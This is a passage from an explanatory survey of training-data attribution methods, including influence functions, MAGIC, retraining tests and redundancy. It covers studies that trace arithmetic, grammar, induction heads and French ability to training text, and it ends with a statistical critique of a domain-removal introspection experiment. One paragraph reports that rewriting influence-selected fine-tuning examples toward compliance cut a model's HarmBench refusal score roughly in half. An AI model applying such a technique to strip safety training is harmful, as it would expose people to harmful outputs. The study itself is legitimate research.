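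Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of 1 per cent of the training data. For a small image classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC requires smooth training, in which a small change in the weight of an example must not change the derivatives abruptly. Many standard training procedures have to be modified to meet this condition.

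Each test question also needs its own pass back through the training run. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, need fewer passes because they measure weighted combinations of questions and estimate the individual effects from the results. With the same number of passes, their methods beat the alternatives on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model. Both models are far smaller than the ones whose capabilities people most want to trace.

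### Longer runs and less reliable scores

MAGIC is one of a family of methods that follow the training run, or trajectory. Most of the others save time by approximating each update. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied where these methods' errors come from in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. To measure an example's true effect, they left it out of a single update, continued the run as before, and compared the final losses.

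The usual formulas for estimating influence assume plain gradient descent, but developers nearly always use AdamW, which adjusts each step using averages of past gradients. Deng and colleagues found this mismatch and corrected the formula for AdamW. For GPT-2 at the highest learning rate they tried, the correction raised the correlation between the estimates and the true effects from 0.37 to 0.73. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.

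The remaining errors depended on the learning rate and on the number of updates after the model saw the example. Each update adds a small error to the straight-line approximation, and larger steps add larger errors. The scores were nearly perfect for examples close to the end of training and much worse for those near the start.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC while a model was learning a new capability. They trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on data that was half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but never problems that add and then multiply. The test was a fixed set of 200 problems that add first, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The larger model eventually solved all 200, and models trained without arithmetic solved none.

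The calculation broke down over the whole run of the 86-million-parameter model. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent with each step back through the run, enough to multiply it by more than $10^{50}$ over 30,518 steps, and 44.7 per cent of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the size of the derivative produced usable numbers, but their LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. With 12 retrained models per seed, neither result is distinguishable from chance.

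Scores for short stretches of training were far more accurate. The researchers took saved copies of the 152-million-parameter model, trained each for 100 more steps, and calculated the influence of the new data over those steps only. They did this at four stages, from before the model could solve any test problem to when it could solve most of them. To check the scores, they retrained 48 times at each stage, leaving out a different random 1 per cent of the data each time.

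| Stage | Problems solved at the start (of 200) | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 | 0.991 |
| Skill appearing | 17 | 0.863 |
| Skill forming | 89 | 0.992 |
| Skill present | 174 | 0.991 |

The success depended on keeping the stretches short. In one series of tests on the smaller model, the LDS was at least 0.57 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Lee and colleagues changed the batch size along with the number of steps in some comparisons, so they don't attribute the drop to length alone. Gradient similarity calculated from a single saved copy of the model scored close to zero, even on short stretches where MAGIC worked.

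A short stretch covers about 13 million tokens of new text, compared with 3 billion for the whole run. Within a stretch, the number of test problems answered correctly changed by no more than a few. The scores correctly predicted small changes in loss, so they show which text was reducing the loss at that moment, but not which text was responsible for the later jump from 0 to 200 correct answers.

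### Single documents and whole families

Even accurate scores may apply to only one training run. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs that differed in seed, batch size or training algorithm, and found correlations between the rankings of −0.01 to 0.09. A list of the blocks that most helped one model learn arithmetic would therefore be almost no help in predicting which blocks helped another model trained on the same text.

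Patterns across kinds of text were more stable. The arithmetic text was of four kinds: worked examples, which set out a problem and its solution in the format of the test; verbal procedures, which described the steps in English; code traces, which expressed the steps as a program; and primitive facts, which gave isolated calculations such as 88 × 2 = 176. Worked examples and primitive facts were over-represented among the highest-scoring blocks, whatever the seed or settings.

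To test whether the model needed these families, the researchers removed them from the training data. Each run started from the copy that could solve 17 problems, continued training for eight passes over the data, and left out the same number of blocks. They ran three seeds for each removal.

| Text removed | Problems solved (mean, of 200) | Share of the most helpful 5% of blocks, relative to chance |
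|---|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 | – |
| Worked examples | 0 | 2.64 |
| Primitive facts | 126 | 2.14 |
| Code traces | 139 | 1.39 |
| Verbal procedures | 143.7 | 1.21 |
| A quarter of the web text | 163 | 0.16 |

Worked examples were the only family necessary for passing this test from this starting point. The four arithmetic families rank in the same order in both columns, which suggests that the scores contain useful information about whole families. However, two unrelated rankings of four families would match by chance one time in 24.

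It is less clear what the removal shows about arithmetic itself. Worked examples were the only family in the format of the test. The trained models solved up to 99 per cent of some simpler problems written as formulas or in a style they knew, but at most 2 per cent of the same problems in ordinary English. A model trained without worked examples may therefore be able to do the arithmetic but unable to set out its answer in the required form. Removing any arithmetic family also reduced the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50 to 43 per cent, while removing random blocks left it at 50. That reduction alone could explain the small losses for code traces and verbal procedures.

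The same families were also over-represented among the most harmful blocks, by almost the same amount. Worked examples made up 2.64 times their expected share of the most helpful blocks and 2.43 times their expected share of the most harmful. Their average score was close to zero and changed sign between stages, so adding up the scores for each family would not have revealed that the model depended on worked examples.

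### Why adding up scores can miss a redundant group

Influence functions and MAGIC both predict the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of its members. This sum can be inaccurate even in a very simple model. In the example with ten training answers, suppose that five of them, including the 15, average 9 and the other five average 3. Removing the higher five moves $\theta$ from 6 to 3, a change of −3, but their estimated effects add up to only −1.5, because each estimate assumes that the other nine answers are still in the training data. *Rescaled Influence Functions* reports that estimates also tend to be too small for removals in logistic regression, a standard statistical model, when it has many parameters relative to the number of examples.

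Bae and colleagues found that, in neural networks, the error of the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more examples. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) adapts their PBRF to groups by changing the weight of all the members together. The usual influence formula matches the group's response only for very small changes in weight, so the paper compares its estimates with the full, curved response.

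Redundancy makes the problem much worse. Suppose the loss on a test question starts at 2, and each of ten documents teaching the same fact halves it. With all ten, the loss is about 0.002. Slightly changing the weight of one document hardly affects this loss, and the ten influence scores add up to only about 0.014. Removing all ten documents raises the loss by about 2, nearly 150 times as much. Each score is correct for a small change to one document, but adding the scores makes the group look unimportant.

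In the toy model with eight domains, when any one of them is enough for the capability, a method that perfectly predicted single removals would give all eight a score of zero. Datamodels are also inaccurate here, because they use a linear formula, which can't represent a capability that any one of several sources can supply. A given domain matters only when the other seven are all missing. If each random subset includes each domain with a probability of one half, this happens in one of every 128 subsets, so each domain's coefficient is 1/128 and all eight add up to 1/16, although removing all eight domains destroys the capability. If the probability is one eighth, each coefficient rises to 0.39 and the total to 3.1, about three times the true effect.

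The standard test of attribution methods is unlikely to reveal this weakness. Removing a random 1 per cent of the data leaves about 99 per cent of every large redundant group, so a method can achieve an LDS of 0.99 without being able to predict what happens when the whole group is removed. To test for redundancy, researchers have to remove related documents together, as Lee and colleagues did with their document families.

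### A test with a known source

Researchers usually don't know which documents taught a model something, so they can't easily tell whether a list of influential documents is right. To create test cases where the source is known, Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and removed the sentences that contained it from the training data. They trained two models with the same initial parameters, one on the full data and the other on the remaining data. They then kept only the test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second got wrong. The removed sentences should be the source of those correct answers, so a good attribution method should rank them highly.

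The models used the GPT-2 design and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For the grammatical tests, the researchers compared a correct sentence with an almost identical incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten contained the construction being tested.

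For the largest model, the best method reached 86 per cent on sentences such as "There are few cars", at most 51 per cent on two other constructions, and 30 per cent on reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, the best results were 35 per cent for a model trained on mixed, openly licensed text and 26 per cent for one trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC was the most consistent method, TrackStar was best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest. A keyword search found the right sentences every time for reflexive pronouns, but it did no better than the best influence method on the other tests.

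A low percentage doesn't always mean the method was wrong. Many of the other sentences in the top ten were related to the construction, and a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model learn to write "himself". The researchers counted only the sentences removed by their rule as the source, and the model may have learned from sentences the rule didn't cover.

Another difficulty is that the removed sentences may not have been the source of every fact the model lost. For the mixed collection, the full model knew 52 facts that the model trained without the sentences didn't. But overall accuracy on the 601 facts fell by only 3.7 percentage points, or about 22 facts, so the model trained without the sentences must have known about 30 facts that the full model didn't. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. Each comparison used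 one seed, so some of the 52 losses may also be due to interference or chance, and no attribution method could have traced such losses to the removed sentences.

### Agreement between methods

We might trust the result more if several methods picked out the same documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven base models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, a separate model that compares meanings, or shared words. Each scored the same 1,000 training documents.

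Methods agreed somewhat when they used the same kind of information, but little when they used different kinds. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on similar meaning. Even among gradient methods, overall rankings that used the Hessian correlated little with those based on plain gradient similarity.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. The gradient methods agreed well on this test. But the test fits the direction of the relationship separately for each question, so it would count a completely reversed ranking as perfect agreement. Methods can also agree because they make the same error. The comparison shows that the choice of method matters a lot, but only retraining can show which method is right.

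### Deleting influential examples and rewriting them

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used retraining to test whether influence scores can guide changes to a model's behaviour. They studied supervised fine-tuning of four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviour they tested was refusal to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5 per cent of training examples estimated to encourage this behaviour most and the 2.5 per cent estimated to discourage it most.

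Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. The researchers then kept the questions but rewrote the responses so that they either declined to answer or answered anyway. This changed the behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

The same contrast appeared in refusals of harmful requests by the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. After normal fine-tuning, the model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a safety test where higher is better. Deleting the examples estimated to have taught refusal most lowered the score to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting those influential examples to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for rewriting random examples.

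Influence scores can therefore identify good places to change a model's training even when they fail to identify data that the model needs. Deleting examples removes one source of a behaviour, but the remaining examples or pretraining may still supply it. Rewriting examples adds ones that teach the opposite, so Luo and colleagues don't treat it as a test of what the influence formula predicts. Deletion could have failed because the data was redundant, because the scores were inaccurate, or both, and their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

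## What attribution has found about where capabilities come from

Lee and colleagues traced arithmetic ability to training text. The scores for individual blocks of text did not carry over between runs, but patterns across kinds of text did. Other researchers have looked for such patterns in larger models and for other abilities, including recalling facts and judging grammar.

### Facts and reasoning

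If a model answers "(7 − 4) × 7" by recalling a page that contains that calculation, the documents with the most influence on its answer should contain the answer, and a different calculation should depend on different documents. If the model has learned how to do such calculations, the same documents should help with them whatever the numbers are.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic and calculated the slope of a line through two points. The larger one calculated slopes and solved linear equations. Scoring every pretraining document for even one question takes about as much computation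 as pretraining itself, so the researchers sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, and scored them with EK-FAC.

Documents that helped with one slope problem generally helped with the others. Scores for different problems of the same type were strongly correlated in three of the four combinations of model and task, while those for different factual questions were mostly uncorrelated. To check whether similar wording explained this, Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. Most of the correlation disappeared, though the layout of the worked steps seemed to account for some of the correlation.

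The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question (the top 0.01 per cent) for the answer. They found it for 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's, which were more obscure. They found the answer to a mathematical question only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, though the sample did contain some such answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, a search of part of the sample found documents that had the answer to one of the steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but did not rank in the top 500.

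Many of the documents that ranked highly for slope problems showed how to calculate a slope. At least one such document was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. One was a short JavaScript function that takes two points and returns the equation of the line through them. Another was a multiple-choice question about the slope formula.

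Pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the most influential documents for the mathematical questions about ten times as often, and other sources of code about twice as often, as chance would predict. Many Stack Exchange pages mix code with explanation, so the result fits the suggestion by Zhao, Fang and colleagues that such mixed pages, rather than standalone programs, help with mathematics. However, the same sources were also over-represented among the documents with the most harmful influence, so the rankings don't show whether adding more of them would improve a model.

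The study by Ruis and colleagues gives mixed evidence that facts depend on few documents and reasoning on many, although other researchers often summarise it as showing this. The study divided each document's influence by the amount of information in the answer, which is larger when the model found the answer less predictable. By this measure, individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, and the total influence varied less from question to question. Both results are consistent with reasoning drawing a little from each of many documents. But for the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a bigger share of the total positive influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones, which suggests the opposite. The researchers suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, and they add that the difference could be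 noise. Facts and reasoning differ more clearly in what the documents contain, and in whether the same documents help with several questions, than in the number of documents.

The models may also have learned arithmetic from a few rare documents. A sample of 2.5 billion tokens would probably miss these, and the documents that ranked highly would then be relatively unimportant. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the documents they found were plainly relevant and the correlations were strong. They checked their scores by removing influential examples from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model, which lowered its accuracy more than removing random examples did. They did not retrain a model without the influential pretraining documents, so the finding about pretraining relies only on the scores.

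### Regions of the training data

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) averaged scores over whole regions of a corpus because they considered scores for single documents too noisy. They used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and an automatic classifier that assigns each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. A page's topic might be literature, and its format a customer support exchange. They took up to 10,000 documents from each of the 576 combinations, which they call bins, for a total of about 5.7 million.

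The researchers compared four multiple-choice tests, chosen to separate social from scientific subjects and reasoning from knowledge. For each test, they calculated each bin's average influence and converted the averages to standard scores, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the bins.

| Test | What it measures | Formats with the most positive influence | Effect of unlearning influential documents, compared with random ones on the same topic |
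|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Social reasoning | Customer support, FAQs, question-and-answer forums | Clearly more harmful |
| ARC-Challenge | Scientific reasoning | Documentation, academic writing | Slightly less harmful |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Social knowledge | Documentation, academic writing | No significant difference |
| MMLU STEM | Scientific knowledge | Documentation, academic writing | Weak evidence of more harm |

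SocialIQA, which asks about everyday situations and people's reactions to them, differed from the other three tests. Pages about literature and social life had a positive average influence on it and a negative one on the others. Its scores across the 576 bins had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those for any other test. The other three tests correlated more strongly with one another, though the paper gives the range as 0.76 to 0.86 in the text and 0.53 to 0.86 in a caption.

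One unusual bin contributes much to this difference. Pages that the classifier labelled as customer support about literature scored +16.0 for SocialIQA and −7.31 for MMLU Social Sciences. When 576 standard scores have a standard deviation of 1, their squares add up to about 576. This bin contributes $16.0^2 = 256$, or 44 per cent of the variation in the SocialIQA scores. It lowers the correlation between the two benchmarks by about 0.20. It also adds 0.67 to SocialIQA's averages for both literature and customer support, since each is an average of 24 bins. Matlin and colleagues argue that the overall pattern doesn't depend on one bin, but recalculating without this one would test that better than the correlations they report.

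They also found that the sources of social and scientific reasoning differed more than those of social and scientific knowledge. This could equally reflect something particular to SocialIQA, because the science reasoning test resembled the two knowledge tests. Those three all use exam-style questions, while SocialIQA describes everyday scenes. The comparison also leaves out several of the sources most likely to teach science. The classifier was designed for web pages, so the researchers did not assign bins to the code, mathematics, academic papers and Wikipedia articles in the training data.

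Matlin and colleagues tested whether the model needed the high-scoring text by using machine unlearning, which trains a finished model to predict chosen documents less well while trying to preserve its other abilities. For each topic, they made one copy of the model unlearn the documents that scored highest for a test and another unlearn random documents on the same topic. If the scores are right, the first copy should lose more accuracy on the test.

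The influential documents clearly did more damage than the random ones only for SocialIQA. For MMLU STEM, the difference was significant under one statistical test but not another. MMLU Social Sciences showed no significant difference, and for ARC-Challenge the influential documents did slightly less damage than the random ones. Matlin and colleagues therefore call the validation partial, and conclude that in the other cases the scores for a topic did not fully isolate the documents that mattered.

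Even the success with SocialIQA supports only part of their argument. Both sets of documents came from the same topic, so the comparison tests whether the scores rank documents correctly within a topic, not whether social reasoning depends more on literature than on, say, software. Unlearning documents also differs from never having trained on them. Training a finished model to predict certain pages badly can damage whatever it uses to predict them, including abilities it could have learned from other documents.

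### Tracing an internal component

Several mechanisms in a model may contribute to a test score. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traced single components of a model, rather than test scores, to their training data. It concentrated on induction heads. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, and an induction head uses this information to continue repeated sequences. If a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and later "Dr" again, an induction head makes "Okafor" a more likely next word.

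The method replaces the loss on a test answer in the influence formula with a measure of how well the head performs its function, and it uses only the gradients for that head's own parameters. The researchers applied it to four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, and scored all the training data from the period in which the heads appeared. Then they repeated that period of training with altered data.

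Excluding the most influential samples, at most 10 per cent of the data, made the heads develop later or more weakly, and duplicating those samples made the heads develop sooner. Excluding or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect.

The most influential samples covered different subjects but all contained repetition. They included XML files, mathematical LaTeX documents, program code, database records and meaningless strings in which the same few letters recurred. Repetition is a real example of an ingredient that many domains share. If someone removed code from the training data, the heads could still learn from the XML and LaTeX.

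Chen and colleagues' results show that the influential samples mainly affected when the heads developed. Models trained with and without these samples eventually reached similar scores, and the heads continued to develop when the researchers excluded a random 95 per cent of the samples in the period. Chen and colleagues describe the influential samples as necessary for the heads to develop, but the samples were not necessary by the definition used for domains, because the model acquired the same component from the rest of the data.

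The heads appeared suddenly, but the researchers found no sudden arrival of special data that would explain this. Influential samples were spread evenly through training, and samples from earlier or later periods worked as replacements. Chen and colleagues infer that a model accumulates evidence steadily until it has enough to form the heads, and that repetitive text makes this happen sooner.

They also had another language model describe the patterns in 2,000 influential samples from the smallest Pythia and write programs that generated new text with those patterns. Adding this text raised the induction-head score in all four models by 10 to 16 per cent at the end of the period. In the largest model, which is about eleven times the size of the smallest, patterns found with the smallest model raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns found with the largest model itself raised it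 only to 0.521. For this component, at least, a very small model was useful for finding patterns that helped a much larger one.

Strengthening or weakening induction heads also changed in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Chen and colleagues measured this ability as the drop in loss from the first 50 tokens of a passage to the 500th. Excluding the influential samples made the drop smaller, and duplicating them made it larger. They consider this causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that something else may affect both. For example, repetitive text might also improve in-context learning in a way that doesn't involve these heads.

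### Learning grammar without examples

Grammar is a useful test case because researchers can often specify exactly which sentences contain a construction. Those sentences are direct evidence for the construction, while others that help a model learn it are indirect evidence. Abhinav Patil and colleagues (2024) removed the direct evidence for one construction at a time and trained new models. They found that the models could still learn most of the constructions, generally with only modest losses in accuracy.

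Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied unusual English phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which a singular article comes before a plural noun. They trained small models on about 100 million words of text, in which they detected 2,448 such phrases, or about one in every 5,000 utterances. To test a model, they took a correct phrase that was not in the training data and compared its probability with the probabilities of four altered versions. One version had the adjective and number in the wrong order, and the other three lacked the article, the adjective or the number. The model passed only if it gave the correct phrase a higher probability than all four, which would happen by chance 6.25 per cent of the time.

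Models trained on the full collection passed 70 per cent of the tests. Misra and Mahowald then removed all the phrases they had detected and added other text to keep the amount of training constant. Models trained on this altered collection still passed 47 per cent. Seeing the construction therefore helped, but a model could learn much of it without any detected examples.

Their search might have missed a few phrases, so they tested how much a model could learn from a few. They replaced 300 of the phrases with versions in an ungrammatical order, such as "a five beautiful days", and this hardly improved the models' scores on that order, so a few missed phrases are unlikely to explain the 47 per cent. In another experiment, they replaced every detected phrase with a version in an order such as "five beautiful a days". The resulting models passed 43 per cent of the tests for the correct order,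 which they had not seen, but only 37 per cent of the equivalent tests for the order they had seen more than 2,000 times, so something else in English must have helped them learn the correct order.

To find out which other data helped, the researchers also removed constructions that seemed related. Phrases such as "a few days" combine a singular article with a plural noun, and sentences such as "five miles is a long way" treat a plural measurement as a single thing. Models trained without these gave lower probabilities to the unseen construction, and removing even more random text did not have the same effect. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they closely resemble the unseen construction.

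The related phrases mattered much less when the training data also contained the construction itself, so direct and indirect evidence could partly replace each other, as overlapping domains can.

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added evidence instead of removing it and got a less encouraging result. They inserted sentences with invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia text, repeating each sentence up to 100 times, and tested whether a small model learned to use the new words in seven grammatical patterns. For example, a test might check whether an invented name goes with "has devoted herself" or "has devoted himself". Direct evidence would be the correct test sentence itself. Indirect evidence would be a sentence with the same structure but different words, such as one saying that this person "is painting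 herself", or a sentence with a different structure, such as one saying that the person "judges her work".

Direct evidence generally helped. Sentences with the same structure but different words helped in only about half of the seven patterns, and sentences with a different structure rarely helped. For verbs that need an object, repeating sentences with a different structure made the model worse. These sentences ended with the invented verb (for example, "what no prey can" plus the verb), and the model apparently learned that nothing should come after it.

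These findings conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to, because the two studies tested different things. Misra and Mahowald tested whether a model could learn a pattern made of familiar words from all the related patterns in its training data. Oba and colleagues tested whether it could learn the properties of a new word from at most 100 occurrences of one sentence. Their invented words were also single symbols with no recognisable parts or plural endings. When they tried more natural invented words with ordinary endings, in three patterns that depend on whether a noun is singular or plural, models chose correctly more than 80 per cent of the time without any added sentences. So indirect evidence can be enough, but how much a model learns from it depends on the pattern and on the cues in the words.

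### Finding the indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which related phrases might matter before testing them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions to search for indirect evidence without guessing first. It covered the 15 grammatical phenomena that Patil and colleagues had studied, using models with 67 million parameters and a corpus of about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences.

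For each phenomenon, the researchers took pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow the rule. In one pair, a group of patients "didn't investigate themselves" in the first sentence and "didn't investigate itself" in the second. The researchers calculated how much each training sentence contributed to the model's preference for the correct member of such pairs. They excluded the training sentences that hand-written rules identified as direct evidence, and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus. Then they removed the selected sentences from the corpus and trained the model again from scratch.

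Dai and colleagues tested accuracy on different pairs from the ones they had used to select the sentences. To control for the loss of data in general, they also trained models without 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words. They trained another set of models without the 60,000 sentences that a keyword search would select, those sharing the most vocabulary with the test pairs. Each retrained model had the same initial weights and data order as the model it was compared with, and they repeated the whole experiment for five sets of initial weights.

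Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the matched random ones for all 15 phenomena and all five sets of initial weights. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences with similar vocabulary also lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. The effect was fairly specific to each phenomenon. Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, and on any other by a median of 0.3.

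For five phenomena, the corpus contained at least 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, and removing 60,000 of them did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. The researchers chose the direct sentences at random but chose the indirect ones for their high scores, so the comparison does not mean that direct evidence matters less overall.

These effects are much clearer than those Luo and colleagues got by deleting influential fine-tuning examples. A likely reason is that Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so no earlier stage had taught the models any grammar.

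The influential sentences often had part of the phenomenon's structure. Dai and colleagues counted how many of the structural conditions in their rules each sentence met. For the 11 phenomena they could compare, the indirect evidence met such conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences, while its vocabulary was only slightly closer to that of the test pairs. For the pair about the patients, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." Its subject agrees with "themselves", but it lacks the clause that separates the two in the test sentence. A model could learn the agreement from sentences like this and the clause from others.

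However, some of what the study counts as indirect evidence is close to direct. For three phenomena, the rules identify a construction only when it contains words from the test's list. One influential sentence for the agreement between words like "this" and their nouns contains "those products". It shows that agreement, and counts as indirect only because "products" isn't on the list. Removing it tests whether a model can apply a rule to new words, which is easier than learning the rule without seeing examples of it.

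The largest drops were also mostly on phenomena that the models had hardly learned. On one type of question, the original models chose the correct sentence only 31 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They didn't have that capability, so a further drop can't show where it came from. The researchers acknowledge that in such cases removing the data may only have shifted the models' preferences about the wording of the test sentences. The result for the word "only" is more informative, because the models were right 82 per cent of the time and removing the indirect evidence lowered their accuracy by 42 points more than removing random data did.

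Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to check their scores, which took most of the study's roughly 5,700 GPU-hours even though the models were small. They chose the sentences separately for each set of initial weights, so they did not test whether the sentences that mattered to one model would matter equally to another. The 60,000 sentences might make no noticeable difference to models thousands of times larger, which would have far more text to learn the same rule from.

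### French from English pages

The clearest case of a capability from an unexpected source was found without influence scores. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the text of millions of web pages. They filtered out pages that weren't in English, but fragments of other languages remained inside English pages. One page contained "like they say in French: Je ne suis pas un imbecile". According to a reader's notes on the GPT-2 paper, the remaining French came to about 10 megabytes, roughly as much text as twenty novels.

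The researchers gave GPT-2 a few English sentences paired with their French translations, followed by a new English sentence, and it produced a translation. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) describe this as a basic ability in French that the model could show when given such examples. Nobody retrained GPT-2 without the French fragments in its training data, but the inference that they taught it French is safer than similar inferences about arithmetic or grammar, since English sentences can't teach a model most French words.

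The filter judged whole pages, so it removed French pages but missed French text inside other pages, and the model still learned some French. An experimenter who left out French pages this way would have wrongly reported that a model doesn't need French text to learn French. Rathi and Radford cite the case as a reason to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents.

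## Statistical limits of leaving out one domain at a time

A domain's measured effect is the difference between two models' scores. Testing the same models again would change the scores slightly, and retraining could produce noticeably different models. The introspection experiment by Macar and colleagues shows how much a conclusion can depend on this variation. They reported that each domain of preference data was sufficient for detecting an injected concept and that none was necessary.

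### What the margins of error cover

Macar and colleagues give each score with a margin, such as +8.3 ± 2.3 for the model trained without multilingual data, but they don't define the margin. It could be a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, or half the width of a 95 per cent interval, which is 1.96 times as large. It may account only for the limited number of test trials, or also for differences between repeated training runs.

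The naming rates in the same table help to settle this. A naming rate is a simple percentage, so its standard error depends only on the rate $p$ and the number of trials $n$:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 7.0 per cent and 500 trials, the formula gives 1.1 points, which matches the published margin for the model trained without safety data. With 500 trials, it reproduces the published margins for 15 of the 16 domain runs and is off by 0.1 points for the other. The match would not be this close if the margins also covered differences between training runs.

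The same margins could be 95 per cent half-widths if each model had about 2,000 trials, but the results for the official copies of OLMo make this unlikely. The DPO copy has a naming rate of 3.5 ± 0.3 per cent. A standard error of 0.3 fits 5,000 trials, which is the total from the usual 100 trials for each of OLMo's 50 concepts, while a 95 per cent half-width of 0.3 would need more than 10,000. The margins are therefore probably standard errors that cover only the variation between test trials. Because this is an inference, the calculations below give results for both readings. They treat all the runs as independent.

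Even as standard errors, the margins may be too small. The formula assumes that trials are independent, but some concepts are much easier to detect than others. In the finished Gemma assistant, 55 of 500 concepts were detected in at least 90 per cent of trials, and 63 were never detected. If OLMo is similar, ten trials with one concept are less informative about how the model would do on new concepts than one trial with each of ten concepts. Researchers can remove some of this variation without running more trials by comparing two models concept by concept instead of comparing their averages.

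### Did removing any domain lower the score?

Removing multilingual data lowered the detection score from 14.4 to 8.3, a loss of 6.1 points. If the margins are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1.6^2 + 2.3^2} = 2.8,$$

so the loss is about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 3 per cent of the time ($p \approx 0.03$). If the margins are 95 per cent half-widths, the loss is about 4.3 standard errors and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

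However, multilingual data stands out only because it had the largest effect of eight. With eight comparisons, one is much more likely to look unusual by chance. The simplest correction, multiplying the p-value by the number of comparisons, raises it from 0.03 to 0.23. On the half-width reading, the corrected p-value stays below 0.001.

The scores from the eight removals have a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If the margins are standard errors, as seems more likely, test noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.3 even if every removal had the same effect. In that case, the experiment provides no evidence that the domains differ in how much their absence hurts. All eight scores are below that of the full mixture, but they aren't eight separate pieces of evidence, because one lucky result for the full mixture would put them all below it.

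### Sufficient compared with what?

Safety data alone gave the lowest score of any domain, +3.8 ± 2.7. Whether that counts as success depends on the comparison.

| Safety data alone (+3.8) compared with | Difference | p if ± is a standard error | p if ± is a 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model (−11.5) | 15.3 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Zero, meaning no detection | 3.8 | 0.16 | 0.006 |
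| DPO with shuffled pairs (+0.6) | 3.2 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

Training on safety data clearly changed the model, but under either reading its effect is not clearly different from that of shuffled pairs, which are the fairer baseline. Macar and colleagues write in their LessWrong summary that the run with shuffled pairs failed, yet they count safety data as sufficient.

The comparison with shuffled pairs also weakens the result for other domains. If the margins are standard errors, language tasks ($p \approx 0.12$) and mathematics ($p \approx 0.05$) are not clearly better than shuffled pairs either. After correction for eight comparisons, only general and multilingual data are clearly better, and instruction following is borderline. If the margins are half-widths, every domain except safety beats the shuffled pairs even after correction. The shuffled run's margin of 2.8 points contributes much of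 this uncertainty and appears in all eight comparisons, so testing that model on more trials would make all eight more precise.

### Showing that a domain is not necessary

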